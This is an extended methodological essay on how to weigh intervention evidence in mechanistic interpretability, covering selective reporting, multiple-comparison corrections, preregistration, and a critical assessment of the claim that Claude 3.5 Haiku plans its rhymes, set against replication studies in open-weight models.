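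If the hidden state still identifies the input, a complicated enough translation between the hidden state and the algorithm's variables can compute the value of any of those variables. After an intervention swaps that value, the translation can produce a hidden state that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The match between the network and the algorithm may then come from the translation and reveal nothing about the network's own steps.

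"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" reports that, with a flexible learned translation between activations and the algorithm's variables, randomly initialised language models matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of interventions. The task was completing sentences with two names, which a random model can't do. A perfect match under such a flexible translation is therefore about as likely if the model learned nothing as if it learned the algorithm. When the translation was limited to rotations, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's ability to do the task.

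In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of inputs and decided whether the inputs matched in both pairs or neither, rather than in just one. The intermediate results, whether each pair matched, were easy to find with rotations in early layers but not in the third, which seemed to show that the network kept them in the early layers. Flexible translations found them almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent location depended on the method. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in a network each variable is represented.

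One response is to allow only simple translations. Sutter and colleagues think this is sensible for anyone with reason to believe that the model represents the relevant information linearly, but they have no formal argument for that belief. In a follow-up, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) suggest that this restriction isn't enough. They imagine a language model with an added neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject and connects to nothing. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

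Suppose the new neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the verb direction is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5), and the same phrase with "woman" gives (1, −0.5). Patching from the second to the first along the direction halfway between the two axes adds (1, 1) to the first, giving (0, 0.5). The verb value is now plural, so the model continues with "are". This test would wrongly suggest that the subject's gender determines whether the model uses a singular or plural verb.

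The patch resembles the one that worked through a dormant pathway, but here the model always uses the direction that changes the output. Researchers report finding such features with DAS in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using translations slightly more flexible than rotations. In the invented example, the mistake is visible in ordinary behaviour, because the unedited model still continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". An explanation should predict the unedited runs as well as the edited ones.

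Another response is to require that the translation work on new cases. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the problem to an old one in philosophy, which is that if we allow any mapping from physical to computational states, far too many systems count as performing far too many computations. They argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best approached through generalisation and prediction.

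The experiments give this some support. The flexible translation for the names task worked on held-out sentences but failed on names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will generalise. The two explanations therefore predict different results again when the test uses new names.

Attribution graphs are much less prone to this problem because nobody trains the transcoder to match an algorithm. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers also fixed the labels and groups before they measured any intervention. Grouping and labelling features by hand is still a kind of translation, so a circuit deserves more suspicion if someone revised its groups until the interventions worked.

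### When rivals agree on everything of interest

Some rival explanations predict the same result for every possible experiment, in which case it may not matter which one is right. Geiger and colleagues give an example with four binary inputs. One description has three steps: check whether the first two inputs match, check whether the last two match, and compare the results. The steps in another are to check whether the first two match, compute the answer directly from all four inputs, and copy it to the output.

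The two descriptions translate exactly into each other, even though they sound like different algorithms. The last two inputs match precisely when the result of the first check equals the final answer, so the missing variable can always be recovered. The first check helps produce the answer in the three-step description but is a by-product in the other. Changing the first check "and nothing else" doesn't settle which description is right, because that means holding the second check fixed in one description and the answer fixed in the other.

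Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They point out that someone who wants an explanation only for prediction or control may not need a unique one. Picking the simplest explanation doesn't work in general, because sparsity wasn't enough to identify a single explanation in their experiments. It also seems arbitrary to reject a quite different account because it has one extra node.

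Most rival explanations in circuit research predict the same results for the experiments already run, but might predict different results for the next one. Joshi and colleagues use the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. They recommend stating which explanations the available evidence can't distinguish.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to predict Haiku's answer to the Dallas question doesn't need to know whether the California features stand for the state or carry "Sacramento", but someone who wants to predict its answers to other questions about California does. Similarly, one small set of neurons is enough for a researcher who only wants to flip an answer, but monitoring or disabling a behaviour requires knowing whether it can also arise by another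 route.

A researcher who can't rule out every rival explanation can still report what the remaining ones have in common. In the XOR series, the tests favoured one set of neurons but could not distinguish between patterns of connections, so the evidence supports a claim only about the neurons. For the Dallas prompt, if the Texas features help produce "Austin" in every remaining explanation, she can claim that they do so without establishing how much they contribute or what happens between them and the answer.

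## Correcting for selective reporting

A likelihood ratio is valid only if readers would have heard about the result however it came out. Published interventions rarely meet this condition, because researchers choose which prompts to write up, which features to group, which layers and strength to use, and which results to print. They can't avoid these choices and often make them sensibly. But each choice gives a wrong circuit another chance to look right, so a success picked from several attempts is weaker evidence than the same success in a single planned test.

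### Which prompts become case studies

In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find the share hard to quantify. The examples they present are success cases, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample".

This bias mainly affects claims about how often a model works in a certain way. Suppose a team traces 100 prompts, understands 25 of them, and finds two-step reasoning in 20 of those 25. The rate is 80% among the prompts it understood, but it could be anywhere from 20% to 95% among all 100. The team can't assume that the other 75 prompts resemble the 25, because the method fails systematically on some kinds of prompt, such as those where the interesting computation happens in attention. The case studies alone would probably make Haiku's computations seem tidier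 than they are.

The figure of a quarter is the share of prompts on which the researchers judged that they had learned something satisfying, not the success rate of their interventions. Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to run validation experiments only after choosing a case study. If they kept to this, they chose cases because the graphs were interesting, before knowing whether the interventions would work. This is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't prevent them from later dropping a case whose validation failed.

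To detect this kind of selection, a reader can check how many prompts the team tried and where the prompts came from. Drawing prompts at random from a named dataset leaves less room for choice than writing them by hand. Ameisen and colleagues scored their graphs on 260 randomly chosen pieces of text, after filtering out trivial cases, and published a random sample of the graphs. Their correlation of 0.72 between influence in the graph and the effect of ablation is also an average over a set of prompts rather than a hand-picked success. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* separates judgements on selected prompts from benchmarks of how well a method predicts interventions.

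### What an existence proof covers

Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a specific mechanism operates in certain contexts. An existence proof needs only one sound case. However many other prompts the team discarded, the Dallas prompt is enough to refute the claim that language models never work out an intermediate step without writing it down.

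The number of prompts a team tried still affects how strong its evidence is. If each prompt has a 2% chance of producing a convincing but false story about two-step reasoning, a team that tries 100 prompts has an 87% chance of finding at least one. New tests on the chosen prompt help because their results played no part in the choice. The swaps to Georgia and British Columbia therefore guard against selective reporting better than another look at the graph that made the Dallas prompt attractive.

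The defence therefore covers claims such as "Haiku uses its Texas features to answer this prompt" and "Haiku can take an intermediate step internally". It doesn't cover claims that Haiku usually does so, that it uses the same circuit for other states, or that a mechanism is absent. On the last point, Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods failed to find a problem, this would be only modest evidence that a model isn't dangerous, because they could easily have missed it.

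### Which features are grouped

A researcher who has eight candidate features for a "Texas" group can form 255 groups from them. If she adjusts the group until suppressing it removes "Austin", the result will exaggerate how well she understood the group beforehand. Looking for similar features doesn't remove this freedom, because *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that transcoder features can have different causal effects even when the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote are similar.

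Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured any perturbation, so they couldn't tune the groups to the intervention results. They had already seen the graph, however, so a match between the groups and the graph is not independent evidence. They also tagged some important nodes in the original graph so that pruning would keep them. If a tagged node appears in the published graph, that doesn't show that automatic pruning would have kept it.

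Readers should check whether the paper states a rule for group membership and whether any features that fit the label are missing from the group. Lindsey and colleagues published interactive graphs, which make the second check possible. Repeating the intervention with each feature left out in turn also helps. A result that depends on one questionable feature deserves less confidence than one that holds whichever feature is left out.

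### Which layer and strength are used

In their acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues chose, for each supernode, the range of layers that suppressed the answer most. They say they typically use the layer with the largest effect. Selecting layers this way exaggerates the effect's size and makes at least some success more likely.

Suppose that a test succeeds with probability 0.9 if the circuit is right and 0.2 under a rival explanation. A success in one planned test has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Now suppose that the researcher tries five layers whose results are independent, and reports the best one. The probability that at least one layer succeeds is

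1 − (1 − 0.9)⁵ ≈ 1.00 under the circuit, and

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.67 under the rival.

The ratio is now only about 1.5. Someone who began with even odds should be 82% confident in the circuit after the planned test, but only 60% confident after hearing about the best of five.

Assuming that the five results are independent is pessimistic. A range of layers ending at layer 10 includes almost everything in a range ending at layer 9, so the two edits will often succeed or fail together. If all five results are always the same, trying five layers is no different from trying one, and the ratio stays at 4.5. If the results are partially correlated, the ratio is between 1.5 and 4.5, and we can roughly estimate it by judging how many independent tries the five are equivalent to.

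| Equivalent independent tries | At least one success, circuit | At least one success, rival | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

A researcher who tries four intervention strengths at each of five layers has made 20 attempts, although they will not be fully independent. In the worst case, her best result provides no evidence for her claim.

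She can avoid the guesswork by applying the same selection to the controls. She runs the whole sweep on 100 groups of random active features and takes the best layer and strength for each group. If 30 groups remove "Austin", the probability of success under the rival explanation is about 0.3, and the likelihood ratio is at most about 3.3. This method accounts for the correlation, but it addresses only the rival explanation that any edit of this kind would have worked.

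Reporting every layer is better still. If the five results are independent and the circuit predicts success at every layer, five successes out of five give a likelihood ratio of about 1,800, and three out of five give 1.4. One success out of five gives about 1/900, which is strong evidence against the circuit, yet it would look like a success if only the best layer were reported. Correlation between layers weakens the evidence from five successes, and if the layers are perfectly correlated, five successes are no stronger evidence than one.

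Intervening on a real circuit isn't expected to have the same effect at every layer, so the researcher should use the graph to predict which layer ranges ought to work, and then report the results for every range tested. Ameisen and colleagues did something close to this for the "Analytics" features in the acronym example when they stated the expected pattern and plotted the effect for each end layer.

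Selective reporting weakens the evidence less when a success would be very unlikely under the rival explanation. With the guessed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.02, the California swap had a ratio of 40 against pure memorisation. If it were the best of five independent attempts, the ratio would still be about 10.

Readers can sometimes spot a tuned strength by comparing experiments. The Dallas swaps used 2× for US states and 8× for other places, which suggests that the team adjusted the strength to the result. Lindsey and colleagues give more information in a study of how Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced the antonym features with synonym features, set to six times their strength on a synonym prompt, and the model gave synonyms. They also report that the edit began to work at about 4× in all three languages, so 6× wasn't the only strength that worked.

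### Which results are shown

Leaving out failed tests makes good and bad methods look alike. Suppose two teams each test ten circuits once, and a test succeeds with probability 0.9 if the circuit is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. If six of the first team's circuits are right, it can expect 6.2 successes, of which 0.8, or 13%, come from wrong circuits. If only two of the second team's circuits are right, it can expect 3.4 successes, 47% of them from wrong circuits. If both teams publish only their successes, both report a perfect record, and readers don't have the failure counts they would need to tell which team's results are more reliable.

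A long run of successes can be a warning sign. Even if every circuit is right and each test succeeds with probability 0.9, the chance of 20 independent successes in a row is only 12%. The tests may have been easier than they looked, or some failures may not have been reported. Readers can also list the effects the graph predicts and check which ones the paper leaves out.

Both Anthropic papers include some awkward results, such as inhibiting "state", which barely changed the Dallas answer, and the 91 that didn't fit a neat explanation of addition. But readers have no count of failed validations across all the cases, so they can't calculate a failure rate from these examples.

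### How much a discovered circuit depends on the sample

Selection can begin before any validation experiment, because the choice of prompts and settings affects which circuit a researcher finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this effect for automated circuit discovery. The methods studied score each connection on many prompts, combine the scores, and keep the connections that matter most.

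They first measured effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that end with one of two names. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a typical connection's effect was about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Even with exact measurements, the choice of prompt matters. If a connection's effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the strongest of five random prompts will show an effect of about 1.6 on average.

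The team then reran circuit discovery on varied sets of prompts, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The table shows averages over models and tasks, and how often the circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

| How the prompts varied | Jaccard index | Different answer from the model |
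| --- | --- | --- |
| Resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two 20-connection circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 14 connections. Resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than drawing new ones, which is odd because the two should produce similar variation if the datasets are the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives a change of prompts better than its individual connections survive sampling noise. The rows are not perfectly comparable because the team didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks.

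Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of the same method produced circuits for completing a year that had 28 and 10 connections and shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the circuits gave a different answer from the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. A researcher who had run only one version would have had no sign that the other circuit existed.

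On the task with two names, the lowest overlap was 0.071, meaning that the two circuits, of six and nine connections, had only one connection in common. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 69% of prompts, which makes the low overlap less worrying, because there is little reason to expect two poor explanations of a behaviour to be similar.

The study covers three simple tasks and one family of discovery methods, and its exact measurements cover only one task in one model. It also counts every connection equally, so a core set of connections could be stable even if others vary. An attribution graph avoids the averaging step because it describes a single prompt, but a reader can't tell from it whether a slightly different prompt would give the same graph.

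Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts and reporting the average Jaccard index and the variation in the circuit's error. They also want researchers to vary the settings and the strength of the intervention. A circuit that appears under only one combination may still be useful, but readers should know that it depends on that combination.

### Finding structure in networks that have learned nothing

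In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions in its brain. They had tested so many small volumes of tissue that some passed the usual significance threshold by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that produces an explanation from a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

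The paper's simplest example uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights. It tests whether directions in the network's activations on 300 film reviews correlate with whether each review is positive. Some correlations have *p* below 0.05, although the network has learned nothing about films or language. Without a correction, testing 600 directions unrelated to sentiment should produce about 30 *p*-values below that threshold by chance.

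One common correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applied it when comparing clusters of neurons with random groups. The researcher sorts her *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

p(k) ≤ kα/m,

and accepts the first *k* results. For example, suppose that five layers give p-values of 0.004, 0.03, 0.04, 0.2 and 0.6, and α is 0.05. Three are below 0.05, but the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first result survives. The 2021 paper notes that the procedure relies on independent experiments, and tests on neighbouring layers of one model don't meet that condition.

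The correction removes the false discoveries in the BERT example, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes cases that the correction can't fix. An effect in a trained network may be far larger than chance would produce, yet about as large as the effect in a randomised network. Researchers can check for this by running the same analysis on both networks. In the paper's test of classifiers trained on activations, this comparison eliminated some discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise only one block of the network, or use a partly trained version, to test more specific alternative explanations.

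A fully random network is a poor comparison for the Dallas swap. It can't answer "Austin" before the edit, so there is no reason to expect the edit to make it answer "Sacramento" at 97%. The risk of being misled arises earlier, when researchers find and label features, because even random networks can contain directions that seem meaningful. For an intervention, it is more informative to randomise only the component under test, as Makelov and colleagues did when they tested an MLP with random weights.

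The salmon study's text was clear, but its only figure showed the results before correction, and many readers misunderstood the message as a result, according to *Go Figure* (2025), a paper on brain images. *Go Figure* recommends showing results before and after correction, and fading weaker results instead of hiding them. A paper on circuits could similarly plot the effect at every layer and mark the layers that pass the test.

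### Preregistration and replication

Psychology responded to its own false positives partly with preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. Lindsey and colleagues say they didn't formally preregister hypotheses or make a blinded comparison. In several interpretability papers from 2026, researchers preregistered at least part of their work, mostly by committing a document to version control.

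*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematics, is a simple example for other intervention studies to follow. Before computing any result on the held-out data, the researchers recorded how they would split the data for each language model, which layers they would test and how they would compute the direction to edit. They also wrote down six predictions in advance, with a numerical pass mark for each, so they couldn't pick the layer or pass mark that made the held-out results look best.

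A test may also fail to run properly, and researchers can use this afterwards to excuse an unwelcome result. To prevent this, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which learned rules survive a model's training, lists every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counts an unscoreable one as a pass. The paper also names results that would count heavily against its claims. Of the seven that applied, two occurred. It sets aside three uninspected training runs for a later replication.

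*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merging models, reports its failures just as plainly. Of its fourteen original predictions, seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. The researchers had also stated how confident they were in each prediction, so readers can check whether that confidence was justified. They kept every version of the plan, including a revision made after the first results came in. That revision set the criteria for the next experiments and did not change the earlier verdict.

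Replication can change a conclusion even when the original test was planned. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) preregistered a grid of interventions on Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model, and labelled the analyses added during revision as post hoc. The paper then repeated 102 of the experiments on a second collection of text. One group of 32 concerned an apparent symmetry in how the model handles line breaks. After the replication, the paper described the symmetry as specific to the first dataset.

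Automated research makes it easy to record predictions, but also to try again when they fail. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an AI agent has to state the expected result before it runs a causal test of its hypothesis about a component. If the test fails, the agent can generate another hypothesis. Suppose a wrong hypothesis passes one time in five. The chance that at least one of five independent wrong hypotheses passes is then 67%, just as with the five layers. The report should therefore include the number of discarded hypotheses.

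These papers show that preregistration is practical in this field, but they are too few to show how often ordinary findings would hold up under it. Researchers can also get around preregistration by registering an easy test, exploring the data before they register, or leaving a failed study unpublished. The date on a version-control commit is weak proof by itself of when a plan was written, because it normally comes from the author's own computer. A copy filed with an independent registry is stronger proof.

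Not all circuit research should have to start with a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues use attribution graphs to find mechanisms they might not have guessed, and they say some of their results surprised them. A team can explore freely on one set of prompts, write down the resulting circuit and its predictions, and then test them on another set.

### A reporting standard

Most of the information readers need is easy to record during the work but hard to reconstruct afterwards. A report of a circuit intervention should include at least the following.

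1. The denominator: how many prompts the team tried and how it chose them, how many gave a useful graph, how many of those it tested by intervention, and how many tests came out as predicted. If the team discarded circuits or hypotheses along the way, it should count them too.
2. All the layers and strengths tried, with the effect of each. The team should mark the ranges in which the circuit predicted an effect, and show the same sweep for control features.
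3. Failed predictions, including those that the team thinks it can explain. It should say which predictions, labels and groupings it fixed beforehand, and keep tests that didn't work technically separate from tests that gave the wrong answer.
4. Results on held-out prompts that played no part in finding the circuit or choosing the settings. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* scores circuits on one set of prompts and judges them on another, and keeps the second test the same when it changes the scoring.

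The held-out set should be large enough to support the claim. If an intervention works on 16 of 20 independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 56% to 94%. That may be enough to show that the effect isn't limited to one prompt, but the interval is too wide to show whether the effect is nearly universal.

When a paper doesn't say how many settings the team tried, a reader can make a pessimistic guess. If she assumes 20 independent tries, a result that had a one-in-five chance per try under the rival explanation is almost no evidence for the circuit. A result with a one-in-a-thousand chance per try would still have a likelihood ratio of about 50 in favor of the circuit, provided that the circuit made success likely.

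## Assessing the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end on a word that rhymes and makes sense. A language model could choose that word only when it reaches the end of the line, or choose it beforehand and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues call the first strategy improvisation and the second planning, and they conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku often plans. They support this claim with several kinds of intervention, and other researchers have since looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models.

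### The carrot couplet

The main prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the team's attribution graph for "rabbit", important parts are at the newline token between the two lines. Features active on "it" activate features for rhymes with that sound, which in turn activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before Haiku has written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then promote "say 'rabbit'" features just before the final word. The team had expected Haiku to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the end of the line.

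The team first suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme sound at the newline, and injected features for other words and rhyme sounds there. These edits strongly changed the probabilities of the final word. Next they tried an edit at one token at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a feature for "green" from a different poem. The edit had an effect only at the newline.

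The team also looked at the words in the middle of the line. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the team suppressed "rabbit", Haiku changed its wording to suit the other candidate and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The team then let Haiku rewrite the whole line under each edit and estimated the probabilities of the final words from 500 samples per experiment.

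"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when "rabbit" and "green" were injected into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number, the cases are presumably 50 injections, of which 35 succeeded. The 95% confidence interval would then be about 56% to 81%, or somewhat wider because the two injections into one poem aren't independent. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the scoring may have been looser than described.

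The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. They say their transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or Haiku may not always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the team's paper doesn't report steering strengths for these experiments or baseline probabilities.

### Necessity, sufficiency and the label

Suppressing the "rabbit" features tests whether they are necessary. The result shows that Haiku's choice of "rabbit" in this couplet depends on them, at least when the edit pushes them below zero. But the line still rhymed, so they aren't necessary for rhyming. To strengthen the claim, the team could set the planned-word features to zero in every poem where it found them, and report how often the final word changes. Removing the features for all the candidate words together with the rhyme features would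 test whether Haiku can rhyme without them.

The evidence for sufficiency is better because it covers 25 poems. The injection can even override the rhyme, as when injecting "green" after "There once was a bot named Claude," produced "who tried to be helpful and green". So a word's features at the newline can usually determine how a couplet ends. This doesn't show how often Haiku uses such features without intervention, since an injection could succeed in a poem where Haiku had planned nothing. The missing experiments are injections at the strength the features have in poems where they occur naturally, and injections of random features of the same size. A count of how often unedited lines end in "green" or "rabbit" would give the baseline.

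The label implies that the features represent a word Haiku intends to end the line on. They could instead reflect the topic, since a carrot suggests a rabbit with or without a rhyme. The "habit" features count against this, because carrots have nothing to do with habits. Another possibility is that the "green" feature simply promotes "green" as the next word. Injecting it immediately before the final word had no effect, which counts against this. The team also reports that the feature is active on the word "green" in a variety of contexts, including misspellings, so it seems to be an ordinary "green" feature that Haiku also uses for planning.

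Two new first lines would test more directly whether the "rabbit" feature marks the topic or a planned ending. "He saw a carrot and took a bite" keeps the carrot but changes the rhyme, so the feature should be inactive at the newline if it marks a planned ending. "He saw the money and had to grab it" removes the carrot but still rhymes with "rabbit," so the feature should be inactive there if it marks only the topic.

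### What the circuit leaves out

There is little evidence that the circuit is complete, because all the experiments edit features that are already in it. The graph also holds attention frozen, so it doesn't explain how Haiku finds the information at the newline when it reaches the end of the line. Even for the carrot couplet, the full graph has further groups of features, including one for words that contain the "ab" sound in "grab".

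The larger gap in the evidence is the half of the poems in which no planned-word features were found. A researcher with access to Haiku could replace the whole activation at the newline in those poems with the activation from a poem that rhymes differently. If the new rhyme appeared, the transcoder had probably missed something that Haiku stores there. If the old rhyme survived, it must have come from somewhere else.

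### Why the position of the edit matters

Many explanations besides planning predict a change in the final word. An edit might directly cause the model to output "green", or damage the model enough that it no longer produces "rabbit". The position test and the changes to intermediate words distinguish these explanations better than the final word does, and the table shows roughly what each explanation would predict.

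| Explanation | Edit at the newline changes the ending | Edit inside the second line changes the ending | Earlier words adapt to the new ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The feature pushes its word straight into the output | Little | Yes, just before the final word | No |
| Any strong edit disrupts the answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| The edit makes its word the topic, wherever it is applied | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
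| Haiku stores the rhyme at the newline but picks the word at the end | Yes | No | No |
| Haiku plans the word at the newline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reported result | Yes | No | Yes |

The position test excludes the first three explanations fairly well. It can't exclude the fourth, in which Haiku stores the rhyme at the newline but doesn't use it until the last word. Only the change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" is evidence against that explanation, so the case for planning needs both results.

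The published position test covers only one poem. Its edit suppresses the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injects "green", but "rabbit" and "habit" are active only at the newline. If the team suppressed them by multiplying their activations, the suppression had no effect at other positions, which could partly explain the result. Injecting "green" alone at each position in turn would settle this. Repeating the test with random features would show whether any edit at the newline has a large effect on Haiku's line endings.

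The evidence from intermediate words consists of examples. "A powerful habit" sounds as if the model prepared for "habit", but an edit can change the wording of a line without making the new ending easier to reach. To test whether the new wording leads to the new ending, a researcher could remove the last word from edited and unedited lines and measure how often an unedited model supplies the intended word.

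### Planning in the Qwen-3 models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* makes this distinction in its definition of planning. A model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept, and that representation has two effects. It must cause the model to produce the word more than one token later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). A representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" might meet the first condition. It would meet the second only if it also caused the model to write "is", which the model could predict without knowing the capital. The paper isn't a fully independent check on the Haiku study, because one of its two authors, Emmanuel Ameisen, also worked on that study.

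The study traced circuits in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In its simplest task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". It should write "an" if it is going to say "accountant", so the article shows whether the later word influenced an earlier one. Of the five, only the 14B model reliably chose "an" where it was needed, while the two smallest always chose "a".

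The researchers then edited the features for the planned nouns. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Multiplying random active features didn't help. When the researchers froze the other features, so that the planned-noun features could affect the output only directly, the effects became much weaker. This suggests that the "accountant" feature acts largely through intermediate features for saying "a" or "an". The edits barely changed cases that needed "a", perhaps because the models are biased towards that article anyway. On a similar task with the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the edits had little effect, and the models had few planning features to edit.

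This is good evidence that a model can plan one word ahead, but the couplets gave a different result. The researchers generated 985 first lines, and the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its circuit suggests that it mostly improvises the second line rather than planning the rhyme. As that line nears its end, "near end of line" features make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

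To test for planning, the researchers set the rhyme features at the end of the first line to −3 times their activation and injected another couplet's rhyme features at 7 times their activation. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning under the study's definition. The edit also changed the middle of the line more than random sampling does.

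But the changed wording didn't help the model produce the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the original and the edited lines and had the model finish each while steering it towards the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with either line. The model had written different words without preparing for the new ending, so the altered wording in Haiku isn't conclusive evidence of planning by itself.

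A few Qwen-3 circuits contained features for a specific rhyming word before the model wrote that word, such as a "night" feature before the phrase "in the night". The researchers injected such features into fragments of children's stories. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding phrase to it. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare in these models. This differs from the result for Haiku but doesn't contradict it, since Haiku is a different model.

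### Where other models keep the rhyme

Other groups have reached more positive conclusions with simpler tools. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten rhyme families. They computed the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one rhyme and those ending in another, and added 1.5 times this difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

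Changing the rhyme by editing the model's activations at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning. If the edit makes the model treat "dark" as "night", even a model that improvises will look for a rhyme with "night". Maar and colleagues provide better evidence with a regeneration test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. All the models chose the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering were completed with the new rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines were completed with their original rhyme.

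They conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the couplet results for Qwen-3. In the Qwen-3 test, the model was still being steered towards the new rhyme when it finished the line, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. The regeneration test removes the steering before the model finishes the line. However, lines that rhyme with "night" may also tend to be about darkness, and a steering vector computed from such lines could encode the topic as well as the sound. The wording would then favour "night" even if the model had not planned to end on it.

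Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a model encodes at the newline with what it uses. They trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyming word from activations in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the classifiers could predict the word from activations at the newline. They then patched in activations from a first line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline at the best layer produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions (95% interval: 48% to 78%). In every other model, patching the newline had almost no effect, and the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line.

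A model can therefore encode the rhyme at the newline without using it there. The Haiku claim avoids this objection because the team intervened on the features. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between models, since Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the rhyme at the newline and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B does. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline, although they used only five pairs of prompts. The Gemma results make the account of Haiku more plausible because they show an unrelated model using the same position.

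### A matching curve with a different mechanism

In April 2026, Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reported a replication of the position test in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As in Haiku, the edit worked at only one position, but that position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. Jacopin conceded this in a July correction and added that the same edit at the newline had no effect on the rhyme.

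In the later paper, Jacopin examined the discrepancy using six transcoders and four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For all 247 pairs of prompt and injected feature with a detectable effect, the effect was largest when the feature was injected at the final token. Random features also had their largest effect there, though it was far smaller, so the location of the peak is stronger evidence of where any edit reaches the output than of where the model chose its rhyme.

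In the most telling experiment, Gemma 2 2B wrote a whole line after Jacopin suppressed the old rhyme's features and injected "around" at the newline. "Around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end was unaffected, as in the typical line "Around the beach he soon found out." In Haiku, by contrast, the injected word usually came last, which is much harder to explain as the injection only making that word more likely to be the next token.

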